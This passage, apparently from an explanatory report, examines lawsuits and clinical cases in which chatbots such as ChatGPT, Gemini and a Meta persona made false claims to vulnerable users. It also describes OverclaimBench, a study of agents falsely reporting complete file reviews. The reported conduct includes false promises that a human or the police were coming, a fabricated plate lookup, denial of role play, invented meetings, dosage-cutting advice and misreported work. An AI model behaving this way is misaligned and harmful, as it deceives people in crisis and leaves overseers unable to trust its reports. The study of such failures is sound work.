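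ChatGPT twice sent Shamblin a message saying that a human was taking over. The first came around 4 July, after he wrote that he was ignoring his siblings and that staying alive was losing its merit. ChatGPT answered, "i'm letting a human take over from here", said this person was trained to support him, and told him to hang tight. When Shamblin asked whether it could do that, it replied that it could not do so itself and explained, "That message pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT then encouraged him to keep talking to it instead of seeking help elsewhere.

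The second occasion was in the early hours of 25 July, at the end of a conversation of more than four hours in which Shamblin had said that he intended to end his life. The message appears in the log five times in about two minutes, once with the number of the US crisis line, 988. No human joined the conversation. Less than a minute after the fifth message, Shamblin wrote again in almost the same words, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell. He died shortly afterwards.

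Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the log whether the chatbot's explanation in early July was correct. The five messages differ in punctuation, and one is in bold type with extra text about the crisis line. Software that inserts a fixed notice would normally produce the same characters every time, so the variation looks more like a model repeating a formula it picked up in training. But OpenAI could also have had software that prompted the model to give the notice in its own words. The parents' lawyers call the notice a "broken pop-up message", which assumes that the chatbot's explanation was correct.

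How to prevent the message depends on what produced it. If separate software triggered it, someone at OpenAI added a promise of human help to a product that had no humans to provide it, and the company could remove the promise in an afternoon. If the model learned to write the message, OpenAI would have to change the training or check the model's replies before users see them.

Shamblin probably wasn't relying on the false promise of a human on 25 July, his last night, because the chatbot had told him three weeks earlier that it could not bring one. The message could still have harmed him in other ways. It took the place of a reply that might have urged him to call someone. Also, a person who has learned that the promise is false may skip the rest of the message, even when it contains a real phone number. We cannot tell from the log whether Shamblin did.

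OpenAI's fullest public answer to such a suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family had sued earlier. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that the full chat history showed it did not cause his death. OpenAI may well argue something similar about Shamblin, who had considered suicide in high school. But a count of the times a chatbot mentioned help is of little use in judging Shamblin's case if it includes messages promising help that nobody was going to give.

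### Joshua Enneking: a rule for summoning the police

Enneking died in August 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* summarises the allegations of his mother, Karen Enneking. She alleges that ChatGPT told him the chat would be escalated for police intervention if he gave comprehensive details of an imminent suicide plan. He allegedly spent hours giving those details on the day he died, but nobody came. The lawyers describe this as a clear cry for help and say the chatbot had "generated a lie".

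The exact wording of the chatbot's earlier statement would be important evidence. "Police will come if you describe a plan" is an assurance, while "companies sometimes contact the police in such cases" is a vague claim about industry practice, but a desperate person might act on either. The summary does not quote the statement or give the reason the subject came up. Some people ask what would trigger a report because they hope for one, and others because they want to avoid one.

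If the lawyers are right about what Enneking wanted, his is the clearest case of reliance among the three. Brooks had a second way to reach OpenAI and used it, and Shamblin questioned the message and got a retraction. Enneking, on the lawyers' account, did what the chatbot had told him would work, and during the hours he spent doing it he was not calling a crisis line or a relative. The same false rule could also harm someone who fears the police, because that person might hide a plan from the chatbot and perhaps from everyone else.

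### Why waiting looks reasonable

In all three cases, the false statement took the place of a real call for help by describing the call as already made, under way or automatic. This is the same kind of harm by omission as in the gaming example, but with far less time to discover the mistake.

A user cannot tell from the message itself whether help is coming. How soon they can discover that the claim is false depends on what the chatbot promised. A company may take days to review a report, so Brooks could not infer anything from an hour of silence. A human taking over a chat should appear within minutes. Shamblin received each of the five messages within about two seconds of writing, which suggests that software was still answering. Police might reasonably take an hour, and a person who has described an emergency may not have that long.

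Brooks and Shamblin both asked about the claim, but they were asking the system that had made it. ChatGPT had the text of the conversation, including its earlier statement that it had escalated the case, but it could not check a queue of reports at OpenAI. When Brooks asked for proof, the most natural continuation of the text was more detail of the same kind, and the model supplied it. The categories and severity rating made the answer look like a record, but the model had no more evidence for them than for the original claim.

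The chatbot gave Shamblin a better answer when it said that it could not bring in a human, which was correct as far as anyone has shown. It had less basis for its explanation of where the message came from, because a model usually cannot observe the software around it. A user who accepts the retraction as honest may also accept the explanation. In Shamblin's case, the explanation could suggest that the system had at least detected an emergency, and a user might then suppose that someone had been notified.

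Asking a second chatbot doesn't solve this problem either. Gemini could help Brooks with the mathematical theory because it could judge the theory on its merits, but it could not have told him whether OpenAI had received a report. He needed evidence from outside the conversation, such as an email from OpenAI with a case number or a reply from an employee. Even Adler, who had four years' experience of the company's systems, settled the question only by asking the company.

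A product could show users in the chat when help has really been called. The software that arranges a hand-over to a person can display a notice that the model cannot generate, with that person's name and the time they are expected to join. If no notice appears, the user knows to call someone else. But this works only if users already know about the notice, and a person in a crisis will find it hard to study an interface.

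### What OpenAI could really do

The lawsuits give different impressions of OpenAI's capabilities in 2025. Enneking's lawyers write that there was no human review system. The Raine complaint, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI could "flag messages for human review" but did not. Both allegations could be true if the company had reviewers but did not send them conversations like these.

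OpenAI's account supports that reading. In a post about helping people in crisis, published on the day of the Raine suit in August 2025, the company said that when its systems detected a user planning to harm others, trained staff reviewed the conversation and could refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. If that policy was already in force on the day Enneking died, the rule the chatbot gave him was false.

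Review does not guarantee a referral, even when the danger is to others. In February 2026 a shooter killed and injured people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that it had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not tell the authorities. AI CERTs' *OpenAI Lawsuit* reports that, according to OpenAI, its policy requires an imminent and credible risk before it refers a case, which is consistent with the August post. A user who is told that a conversation has been flagged therefore cannot be sure that the company will act on it.

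In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls. A parent can link their account to a teenager's, and if the system detects signs of acute distress, a small team reviews them and can alert the parent. In the August post the company had also said it was considering a feature for contacting someone the user had chosen in advance. Brooks, Shamblin and Enneking were all adults, so parental alerts would not have helped them.

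These arrangements determine which statements about help could be true.

| Statement in a chat | What would make it true |
|---|---|
| "I have reported this conversation to OpenAI" | A reporting tool that the model has actually used. ChatGPT had none when Brooks asked |
| "A human is taking over" | Staff who can join the chat. None joined Shamblin's |
| "Someone at OpenAI may review this" | A review process that covers the danger in question. In August 2025 OpenAI described one for threats to others |
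| "The police will come" | A referral that the police have accepted. In August 2025 OpenAI was not making referrals for self-harm |
| "Your parents may receive an alert" | A linked teenage account, with alerts switched on |
| "I have alerted your trusted contact" | A contact whom the user has named, and a record that the alert went out |

When a chatbot has a feature for contacting others, its statement that it has done so could be true, but the feature doesn't show that it is. Such features may also make false statements more believable, because people who have heard that chatbots can alert a relative have more reason to believe "I have alerted your sister", even on an account where nobody has entered the sister's number.

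In one of the lawsuits over later deaths, the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that his son asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. This complaint is about a failure to get help rather than a false promise of it. If a company responded only by training its chatbot to sound more protective, the chatbot could start promising help that it hadn't called.

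### The California proceeding

California allows a single judge to handle lawsuits that share important questions. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the group as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. It includes the Brooks, Shamblin and Enneking suits.

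Judge Ethan Schulman now runs the proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. In August he approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. In October Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including the Habib case, that it expected to join the proceeding. By 1 December there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

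One central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable for the harm it causes even if the maker took reasonable care. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, to which this rule would not apply. The families argue that design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, are product defects. The question was still open at the start of December.

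The plaintiffs can use the false promise of human help under either theory. If ChatGPT is a product, they can argue that the message Shamblin saw was a design defect. If it is a service, they can argue that a careful company would have noticed its chatbot promising help from staff the company did not have. Under either theory, they would also have to connect the message to the death, which may be harder.

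### How often, and compared with what

The three cases show that ChatGPT has made such statements to people in distress. Shamblin's log and the quotations from Brooks's log would establish this even if OpenAI won every suit. The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because lawyers and reporters hear about the worst outcomes. A user who ignored the message "a human is taking over" and phoned a friend had no reason to sue.

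Many people could receive such a message. Brooks's complaint quotes figures that OpenAI released in October 2025, which put the share of its 800 million weekly users who had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent at 0.15%. That is 1.2 million people a week. If one in 1,000 of them read a false promise of human help, that would be 1,200 people a week, and if one in 100,000 did, it would be 12. The known cases are compatible with either estimate.

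It is also uncertain how much difference an honest reply would have made in each case. It would probably have made only a modest difference for Brooks. In Shamblin's case, the five messages came at the end of a long conversation that, his parents allege, had been pushing him towards suicide all night, so their effect is very hard to separate from that of the rest of the conversation. Enneking might or might not have called someone if he had known that the police were not coming. If his lawyers have described it correctly, his long effort to meet the supposed conditions is some evidence that he would have sought help another way.

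OpenAI holds records that could reduce the first uncertainty and perhaps the second. It could search its logs for promises of human help, count those made without a hand-over to a person, and compare what users wrote after those promises with what they wrote after an honest referral to a crisis line. The comparison would not cover what people did after closing the chat, including whether they called anyone.

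## Cases in which people acted on a chatbot's word

Brooks, Shamblin and Enneking could have lost time waiting for help that nobody had called. Other people have travelled to a place a chatbot named, or changed how they looked after their health because of what it told them. In 2025 Jonathan Gavalas drove to a storage facility near Miami airport to free what he believed was a conscious AI. Thongbue Wongbandue died after setting out to visit a woman who did not exist, and Micky Small twice waited for another woman who did not exist. Scott Winters and the family of Bowen Wan have sued OpenAI over medical advice. Doctors in Seattle have described a man who poisoned himself with a substitute for table salt.

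The chatbot's role is clearest in the journeys, because nobody would have gone to those places without it. Winters and Wan were already ill, so it is harder to say how much harm ChatGPT added.

### Jonathan Gavalas: a plea to free a captive AI

Gavalas was 36 and worked at his father's debt-relief business in Florida. He was going through a divorce, faced a domestic violence charge and had no documented history of mental illness. In August 2025 he began using Gemini, Google's chatbot, for shopping, travel plans and writing. When he tried its voice feature, he told the chatbot it was "way too real". Within days he had bought a premium subscription and was talking to a persona he called Xia.

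Gavalas's father sued Google in March 2026. The complaint, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt*, alleges that Gemini convinced Gavalas that it was "a fully-sentient ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and that he had to lead a war to free it from captivity.

Gemini fabricated a vehicle record to support this invented appeal. Chow (2026) reports in *Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* that Gavalas sent it a photograph of an SUV's number plate. It answered, "Plate received. Running it now", then linked the car to an operation in Miami and told him that federal agents had followed him home. No search took place, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*. Gavalas could hardly have checked the result, because US law restricts who can look up a vehicle's owner. The false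 result also made the rest of the story more plausible, since federal agents would have little reason to watch him if Gemini were an ordinary chatbot.

On 29 September he drove for more than 90 minutes to the storage facility, wearing tactical gear and carrying knives. The complaint alleges that Gemini had told him to intercept a truck carrying a humanoid robot, which would become Gemini's body, and to stage an accident that left no witnesses. The companies and locations were real, according to the Miami Herald's *Lawsuit*, so a real truck could have turned up. None did, but if one had, its driver might have died because of what a chatbot told someone else.

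Two days later Gemini sent Gavalas back to get a medical mannequin, supposedly Gemini's body, from Room 313. He tried to get in, but this mission also failed. He died by suicide on 2 October. According to the complaint, Gemini had by then presented death as the way for them to be together.

Google described the conversations to Chow as part of a lengthy fantasy role play. According to the complaint, Gavalas had asked Gemini in August whether they were role-playing. Gemini said no and called the question a "classic dissociation response", treating his doubt as a symptom. If Google's description is right, Gemini gave a false answer to a question Gavalas seems to have asked sincerely.

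Google also said that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Both claims may well be true, but neither contradicts the story he was acting on. That story was about a conscious AI in captivity, so Gemini's statement that it was an AI may even have fit it rather well. The hotline referrals addressed his distress without disputing the story. To contradict it, Gemini would have had to write that it could not look up number plates and that there was no robot and no truck.

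The case had not gone to trial by the summer of 2026. MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026) summarises Google's argument that nobody can base an injury claim on a "hazard" in words and ideas exchanged with a general-purpose AI model. If a court accepts this argument, the legal status of Gemini's output could decide who bears the loss.

### Thongbue Wongbandue: an address in New York

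Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retiree in New Jersey with cognitive impairments. On Facebook Messenger he exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta had developed from an earlier one made with the celebrity Kendall Jenner. The persona repeatedly told him that she was real and invited him to her apartment, as Reuters' *Love, lies, and AI* (2025) reports. It gave him an address and an entry code, and asked, "Should I expect a kiss when you arrive?", according to IBTimes UK's *Who Is 'Big Sis Billie'?*

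His daughter pleaded with him to stay at home, but he left after dark with a suitcase to catch a train. According to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Chasing a fictitious chatbot* (2025), a tracking device showed his family that he had travelled about two miles and stopped by a Rutgers University car park a little after 9:15 p.m. He had fallen and injured his head and neck, and he died three days later.

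He was hurrying through a car park at night because the persona had invited him to visit. The persona did not make him fall, and a man of his age and health might have fallen at home. His family objected to the trip beforehand, which suggests that they thought it was dangerous or pointless. The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm* reports that his daughter told Reuters she could understand a bot trying to hold someone's attention to sell them something, but that "for a bot to say 'Come visit me' is insane".

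A plain statement that Billie was a computer program would have contradicted the central claim in Wongbandue's case, but not in Gavalas's. Wongbandue might not have understood it, given his impairments. Meta had decided not to require its bots to make any such statement. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, found that the company's guidelines allowed its bots to claim to be real. Meta declined to comment on the circumstances of the death.

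### Micky Small: a soulmate who was always about to arrive

Wongbandue never reached the apartment to see that nobody lived there, but Small did get to her meeting places. Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had used ChatGPT for her scripts for more than a year. In the spring of 2025 it began telling her about past lives, and then that she would meet her soulmate, a writer named Aven. When Small asked whether Aven was real, ChatGPT replied that Aven was "not imaginary" and brushed her teeth like anyone else, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*.

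Bond (2026), in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her*, tells what happened in order:

1. ChatGPT told Small to come to a nature reserve on the coast on 27 April, just before sunset, and to look for a bench near the trailhead.
2. Small went to look at the place beforehand and found no bench. ChatGPT told her it had got the location slightly wrong, and moved the meeting to a beach a mile away.
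3. She went to the beach on the day, and nobody came. ChatGPT told her to be patient.
4. After sunset she went back to her car and asked what had happened. In its ordinary voice, ChatGPT apologised and said that if it had led her to expect something in real life, that was "actually not true".
5. It then returned to the persona it had adopted, Solara, and told her that her soulmate was not ready and that she had been brave to go.
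6. It set a new meeting at a Los Angeles bookstore for 24 May at exactly 3:14 p.m. She went, and again nobody came.

After the bookstore, Small confronted the chatbot, which replied, "I led you there twice." She then reread her conversations to find out how the story had begun, and she did not return to it.

The correct answer in the car had almost no effect on Small, although it was about as clear as a correction can be. Solara immediately followed it with an explanation that Small had a strong reason to prefer. By then she was spending more than ten hours a day with the chatbot, which had promised her a wife and a career in Hollywood. She also had no independent reason to trust the apology over the story, because both came from the same system.

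### How a story survives a failed prediction

A failed prediction should count against the story that produced it. How much it counts depends on how likely the failure would be if the story were true, and an excuse works by making that failure seem likely. The arithmetic follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

odds after the failure = odds before × (chance of the failure if the story is true ÷ chance of the failure if it is false)

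Suppose someone in Small's position is 80% sure that Aven exists, which is odds of 4 to 1. If Aven does not exist, nobody will come. If Aven exists and has firmly promised to come, she might still miss the date one time in ten. The empty beach then cuts the odds to 4 × 0.1, or 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. But if the explanation that Aven was not ready makes it seem that a real Aven would have stayed away eight times in ten, the odds fall only to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. After a second failure, the probability would be 72% with the same excuse both times, and about 4% with no excuse either time. These numbers are invented, but they show how much a one-sentence excuse can weaken the evidence from a missed meeting.

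The excuse also contradicts the promise. During the beach visit, ChatGPT had written that it was "absolutely sure" Aven was coming. Anyone who accepts that a nervous soulmate usually stays away should expect Aven to miss the bookstore meeting too, and might not drive an hour and a half to get there. ChatGPT expressed certainty before each meeting and then gave a reason why that certainty was unjustified, but a person who considers each message separately may not notice the contradiction.

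Gemini's explanation to Gavalas was harder to dismiss because he already believed that agents were following him. According to the complaint, when the truck did not arrive, Gemini told him that it had called off the mission because of "DHS surveillance" (Department of Homeland Security), so he could take the missing truck as further evidence of the agents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that in the following days Gemini told him each move was part of a larger campaign, which allowed a failed mission to count as progress.

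The chatbot needs no plan to do this. After a long conversation in which Aven existed, a reply that kept the story going was a likely continuation. A chatbot produces an excuse that fits everything the user has said, and does so in seconds at any hour, while a human fraudster has to think one up and remember it.

Memory features probably make the story last longer, because they can carry it into a new chat where the user might otherwise get a fresh answer. OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations in April 2025, the month of the first meeting, and Small blames that change for what happened to her and to others she has met. Google gave Gemini a similar feature the day after Gavalas first tried the voice version. The timing alone doesn't prove that memory was to blame in either case.

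Real places also make a chatbot's false claims more believable. Gavalas found a storage facility where Gemini had said there would be one, and Small found the beach. Such matches show only that the model had information about local geography, even though they feel like confirmation. The missing bench was better evidence because it was a specific detail that Small could check before the meeting, and it was wrong.

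Small seems to have stopped believing because she could test the chatbot's claims precisely and more than once. She had an exact minute and a door to watch, and she remembered the earlier failure at the beach. Gavalas saw two claims fail within three days, but the chatbot's story then moved to what would follow his death, a claim he could not see fail as he had the one about the truck.

### Scott Winters: new symptoms as part of an old illness

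Winters, a pastor in his fifties living in Florida, had been unwell since 2022. In 2024, doctors diagnosed a bacterial overgrowth in his gut and chronic prostatitis. He says several doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms for a long time before that. His complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Scott Winters v. OpenAI, Inc*, dates from July 2026. It includes some of ChatGPT's better answers, such as its advice to consult a healthcare provider when he asked about numbness in his thigh in October 2024. The complaint alleges that such advice became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

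According to the complaint, ChatGPT had told Winters by the summer of 2025 that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and had written him a recovery plan. It praised his "careful recliner-based micro-recovery" and suggested that he did not need to treat his dizzy spells as serious until he had at least eight to ten more. He stayed in the recliner, and a couple of weeks later he mentioned tenderness in his groin. ChatGPT told him that it was very likely "another minor piece of the long story" of his existing complaints. Within hours he had blood clots in both lungs. He called an ambulance and survived.

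The groin pain was evidence against ChatGPT's account of Winters's health, but ChatGPT's reply made the pain fit that account. Gemini had done the same with the missing truck, which was evidence against its plot. Winters's old illness was a poor reason to stay calm because it could explain almost any new sensation. Groin pain was also a reason for concern, since clots that reach the lungs usually start in the deep veins of the legs or pelvis.

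The complaint describes harm both from Winters keeping still, which his doctors said had probably brought on the clots, and from his not going to hospital when the pain began. The first claim depends partly on how much a man with frequent dizzy spells would have moved anyway, and the second on whether a hospital would have found and treated a clot in those last hours. Winters's family urged him to see a doctor, and the complaint blames ChatGPT for his not going, but years of unhelpful appointments could also have kept him at home.

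### Bowen Wan: a reduced dose

Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had had epilepsy since her youth. She wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025 and told it she saw it as a friend. Her family sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that she died of a seizure after ChatGPT coached her on lowering the dose of her epilepsy medication. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) draws on the lawsuit and on reporting by the New York Times.

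In one exchange, apparently about an antidepressant, she asked whether they could cut the pills themselves without telling the doctor. ChatGPT replied that she could "absolutely do that". It called this a common practice that some doctors tacitly permit, named it "self-initiated dosage adjustment", and said it especially suited "highly cognitively sensitive" patients like her. Several medical professionals told the New York Times that they had never heard of the term. The name made an improvised idea look like an established procedure, and the compliment gave her a reason to think the usual rule didn't apply to her. Nothing in the reply prompted her to search for the term, though a search would have turned up little or nothing.

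In another message, ChatGPT appears to have urged her to persevere even if her speech was slow and she slept poorly. Anyone changing the dose of a drug that acts on the brain should report such symptoms to a doctor. The message instead described them as hardships on the way to success, so feeling worse could not count as evidence against the plan.

Wan's medication had already become less effective around 2021, and she was having seizures almost daily. She could have died of one even on her full dose. But reducing epilepsy medication is a well-known cause of seizures, so the family's account is medically plausible.

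### A case of bromide poisoning

The medical journal article *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He soon began to hallucinate. For three months he had replaced the table salt (sodium chloride) in his diet with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a syndrome caused by too much bromide that has been rare for decades.

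The medical evidence for bromism is strong. The patient's blood bromide was raised and his anion gap was negative. The anion gap is calculated from routine measurements of blood salts, and bromide can produce this unusual result by interfering with the chloride test. Psychosis from bromism is reversible, which makes it easier to distinguish from a lasting psychiatric illness. However, according to Psychiatric Times (2025), the laboratory results did not suggest bromism until the doctors learned about the exposure.

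What ChatGPT wrote is much less certain. The doctors did not have the man's conversation and relied on his account. When they asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, with no specific health warning. That makes his story believable, but a model can answer the same question differently each time, and the wording of his question is unknown. Bromide does replace chloride in some cleaning products. If ChatGPT told him this and he applied it to food, the harm came from missing context rather than a false statement.

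An OpenAI spokesperson referred reporters to the company's terms of service, which state that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which it presents as supporting medical care.

### What complaints and clinical reports can show

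The sources for the six cases are strong in different places.

| Case | Evidence of what the chatbot wrote | Evidence of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gavalas | Excerpts in his father's complaint | His death, and the complaint's account of his journeys |
| Wongbandue | Messages that his daughter found | His tracker and his hospital treatment |
| Small | Hundreds of pages of logs that she gave to CBS News | Her own account |
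| Winters | Excerpts in his complaint | His emergency treatment, as the complaint describes it |
| Wan | Messages quoted in press reports on the lawsuit | Her death from a seizure, as the lawsuit describes it |
| Bromide poisoning | The patient's recollection | Blood tests and a diagnosis |

Doctors who write clinical reports have examined the patient and are not seeking damages. But they usually have no access to the patient's phone, and they write up a case because it is unusual. A legal complaint often draws on the chat log, but the lawyers who draft it choose the excerpts. Gavalas's father found 2,000 pages of conversation, according to The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit*, and the complaint does not provide full transcripts.

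That selection matters when the two sides describe the same chats differently. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* quotes the Gavalas complaint as stating that "no self-harm detection was triggered", while Google says that Gemini gave him a hotline number many times. The complaint also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times for sensitive content, so perhaps the lawyers mean that no detection led to action. The logs would show how often the number appeared, when, and what Gemini wrote next, but neither side's public statement gives those details.

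The missing evidence is often ordinary. A blood test measuring Wan's level of epilepsy medication would help establish whether she followed the advice. Exporting the bromide patient's chat history might have taken a few minutes. One report with both a complete chat log and medical records would be more useful than several with only one of the two.

### Prior illness

Defendants can point to another cause in most of these cases, and in Wan's the other cause is a serious possibility. Suppose patients with her condition have a 1% chance of a fatal seizure in a year on the full dose and a 3% chance on a reduced dose. One in three deaths on the reduced dose would then have happened anyway, so the chance that the reduction caused any particular death is two thirds. In general, this chance is (r₁ − r₀) / r₁, where r₀ is the risk without the advice and r₁ is the risk with it.

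For a sicker group, with risks of 4% and 6%, the same formula gives one third. The advice still causes two extra deaths per 100 patients, exactly as before. Prior illness can thus weaken the case for compensating a particular family without making the advice any less harmful. In practice a severe illness may well increase the number of extra deaths, because there is less margin for error. (The percentages are illustrative. Nobody has published such figures for Wan.)

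Ill people are the most likely to ask a chatbot about doses and symptoms, so a developer who assesses medical answers by their effect on a healthy adult is assessing them for the wrong person. Similarly, a developer who offers a companionship product to anyone with an account can't assume that all its users are cognitively unimpaired.

### The user's own share

Users play a part in these cases. The man with bromism carried out the experiment himself. Small believed in past lives before ChatGPT mentioned any, and she later said of the conversations, "I was engaging with myself." But she also insists that she never asked for role play. CBS News reports that the episode began when she asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together, and it answered that they seemed to have been building worlds for much longer than a year and a half. The Gavalas complaint similarly alleges that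 Gemini adopted a persona he had not requested.

With a full chat log, one could identify who introduced each element of a story. Small brought an interest in past lives and the hope for a partner, but she could not have gone anywhere without the specifics ChatGPT supplied: a date, a beach, a bookstore and a time, 3:14 p.m. Gavalas provided a number plate, and Gemini told him it matched a federal vehicle. The harm can depend on both a user's readiness to believe and a chatbot's specific false detail, so showing that one contributed does not rule out the other as a cause.

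How much an honest reply would have helped depends partly on the user's own role in what happened. Small asked repeatedly whether Aven existed, which suggests that a consistent "no" early on might have worked. Wan asked about cutting pills before she had a plan, and a refusal that gave a reason might have led her to ask her doctor. The man who replaced his salt seems to have had his own theory about chloride, so he might have found another substitute even after an honest reply.

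### Which cases become known

Medical journals, lawyers and reporters all favour cases with striking outcomes. The Human Line Project, which supports people who have had delusions involving AI, had heard from more than 400 people by the time CBS News reported on it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure measures how many people were harmed by false statements. OpenAI's includes people who would have been ill anyway, and the support group hears only from people who have recognised what happened to them and looked for others with the same experience.

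Some harms are also too subtle to be recorded. The bromide patient's doctors found the cause because his symptoms were dramatic and he eventually told them about his diet. A patient who lowers a dose on a chatbot's advice and slowly gets worse may blame the illness, and so may the doctor, unless one of them brings up the chatbot.

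## Tests of how often AI agents report work they did not do

Researchers can measure how often AI systems make false claims, which case records cannot show, by giving them the same task many times and comparing what each one reports with what it did. The comparison is easiest with agents that work on files, because the software that runs them records which files they open.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, introduced a test called OverclaimBench. Its tasks are long and tedious, but an agent can complete all of them. Some earlier tests instead obstructed the task on purpose, for example by breaking a tool, to see whether the agent would admit failure.

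### How OverclaimBench works

In each of five tasks, an agent receives a folder of files and a request for a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of cloud infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two are a check of 240 mathematical proofs and a work plan drawn from 519 documents about a software team's backlog. Each folder contains one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores and returns full payment-card numbers. The agent is also asked to explain how it scoped its review, which gives it an obvious place to mention files it skipped.

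The researchers ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four models with downloadable weights in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs. Every folder was small enough for each proprietary model to take in all at once, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

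A program then searches the transcript for lines that occur in only one of the files. If even one of these lines appears in the results of the agent's tool calls, the file it came from counts as opened. An agent that searches for a keyword and gets back one such line therefore gets credit for the whole file.

If the agent left any files unopened, a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compares the agent's report with the list of those files. It decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed a complete review. The researchers call a run misleading in the last two cases.

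### What the agents reported

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. In 409 of those 774 (52.8%) they claimed a complete review, and in another 213 (27.5%) they did not mention the unopened files. Altogether, 622 runs were misleading, or 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs.

| Model | Every file opened | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | False claim of full review |
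|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 |
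| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 |

Users see only these reports. The agent admitted a gap in 152 of them. Of the other 988, it had opened every file for only 366, or 37%.

Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Claude Opus 5 wrote "I read all 221 modules" and added that this was "not a sample", but it had not opened 46 of the files. One of those 46 contained the only planted defect that its review missed. In one run on the proofs, however, the same model listed how many it had read in each folder and called the 113 unread ones in the largest folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

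### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects (720 of 1,237), compared with 32.4% (342 of 1,055) for agents that had opened every file. The comparison pools tasks of different difficulty, so some of the gap may come from which tasks drew the most false claims.

The agents missed defects mainly because they had not read the relevant lines. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), probably in part because many of those runs involved the proofs, where defects are hard to spot. Their reports were still safer to rely on, because a manager who learns that 113 proofs are unread can ask someone to read them. A false claim of completeness, such as "not a sample", gives the manager no reason to do so, which lowers c, the chance in the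 expected-harm formula that someone catches the error in time.

Even a true claim to have opened every file is fairly weak evidence that the files are sound, because those agents missed about a third of the defects. In a follow-up, the researchers asked a model to sign off on a single faulty proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model had corrected the faulty step when restating it, without noting the change. It also wrote that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. A record of opened files would not reveal this kind of error, because the model had opened the right file.

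### Delegation to subagents

Agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that do the work and report back. To test whether delegating helps, the researchers did another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, telling the agents to delegate in half of the runs and not to in the other half.

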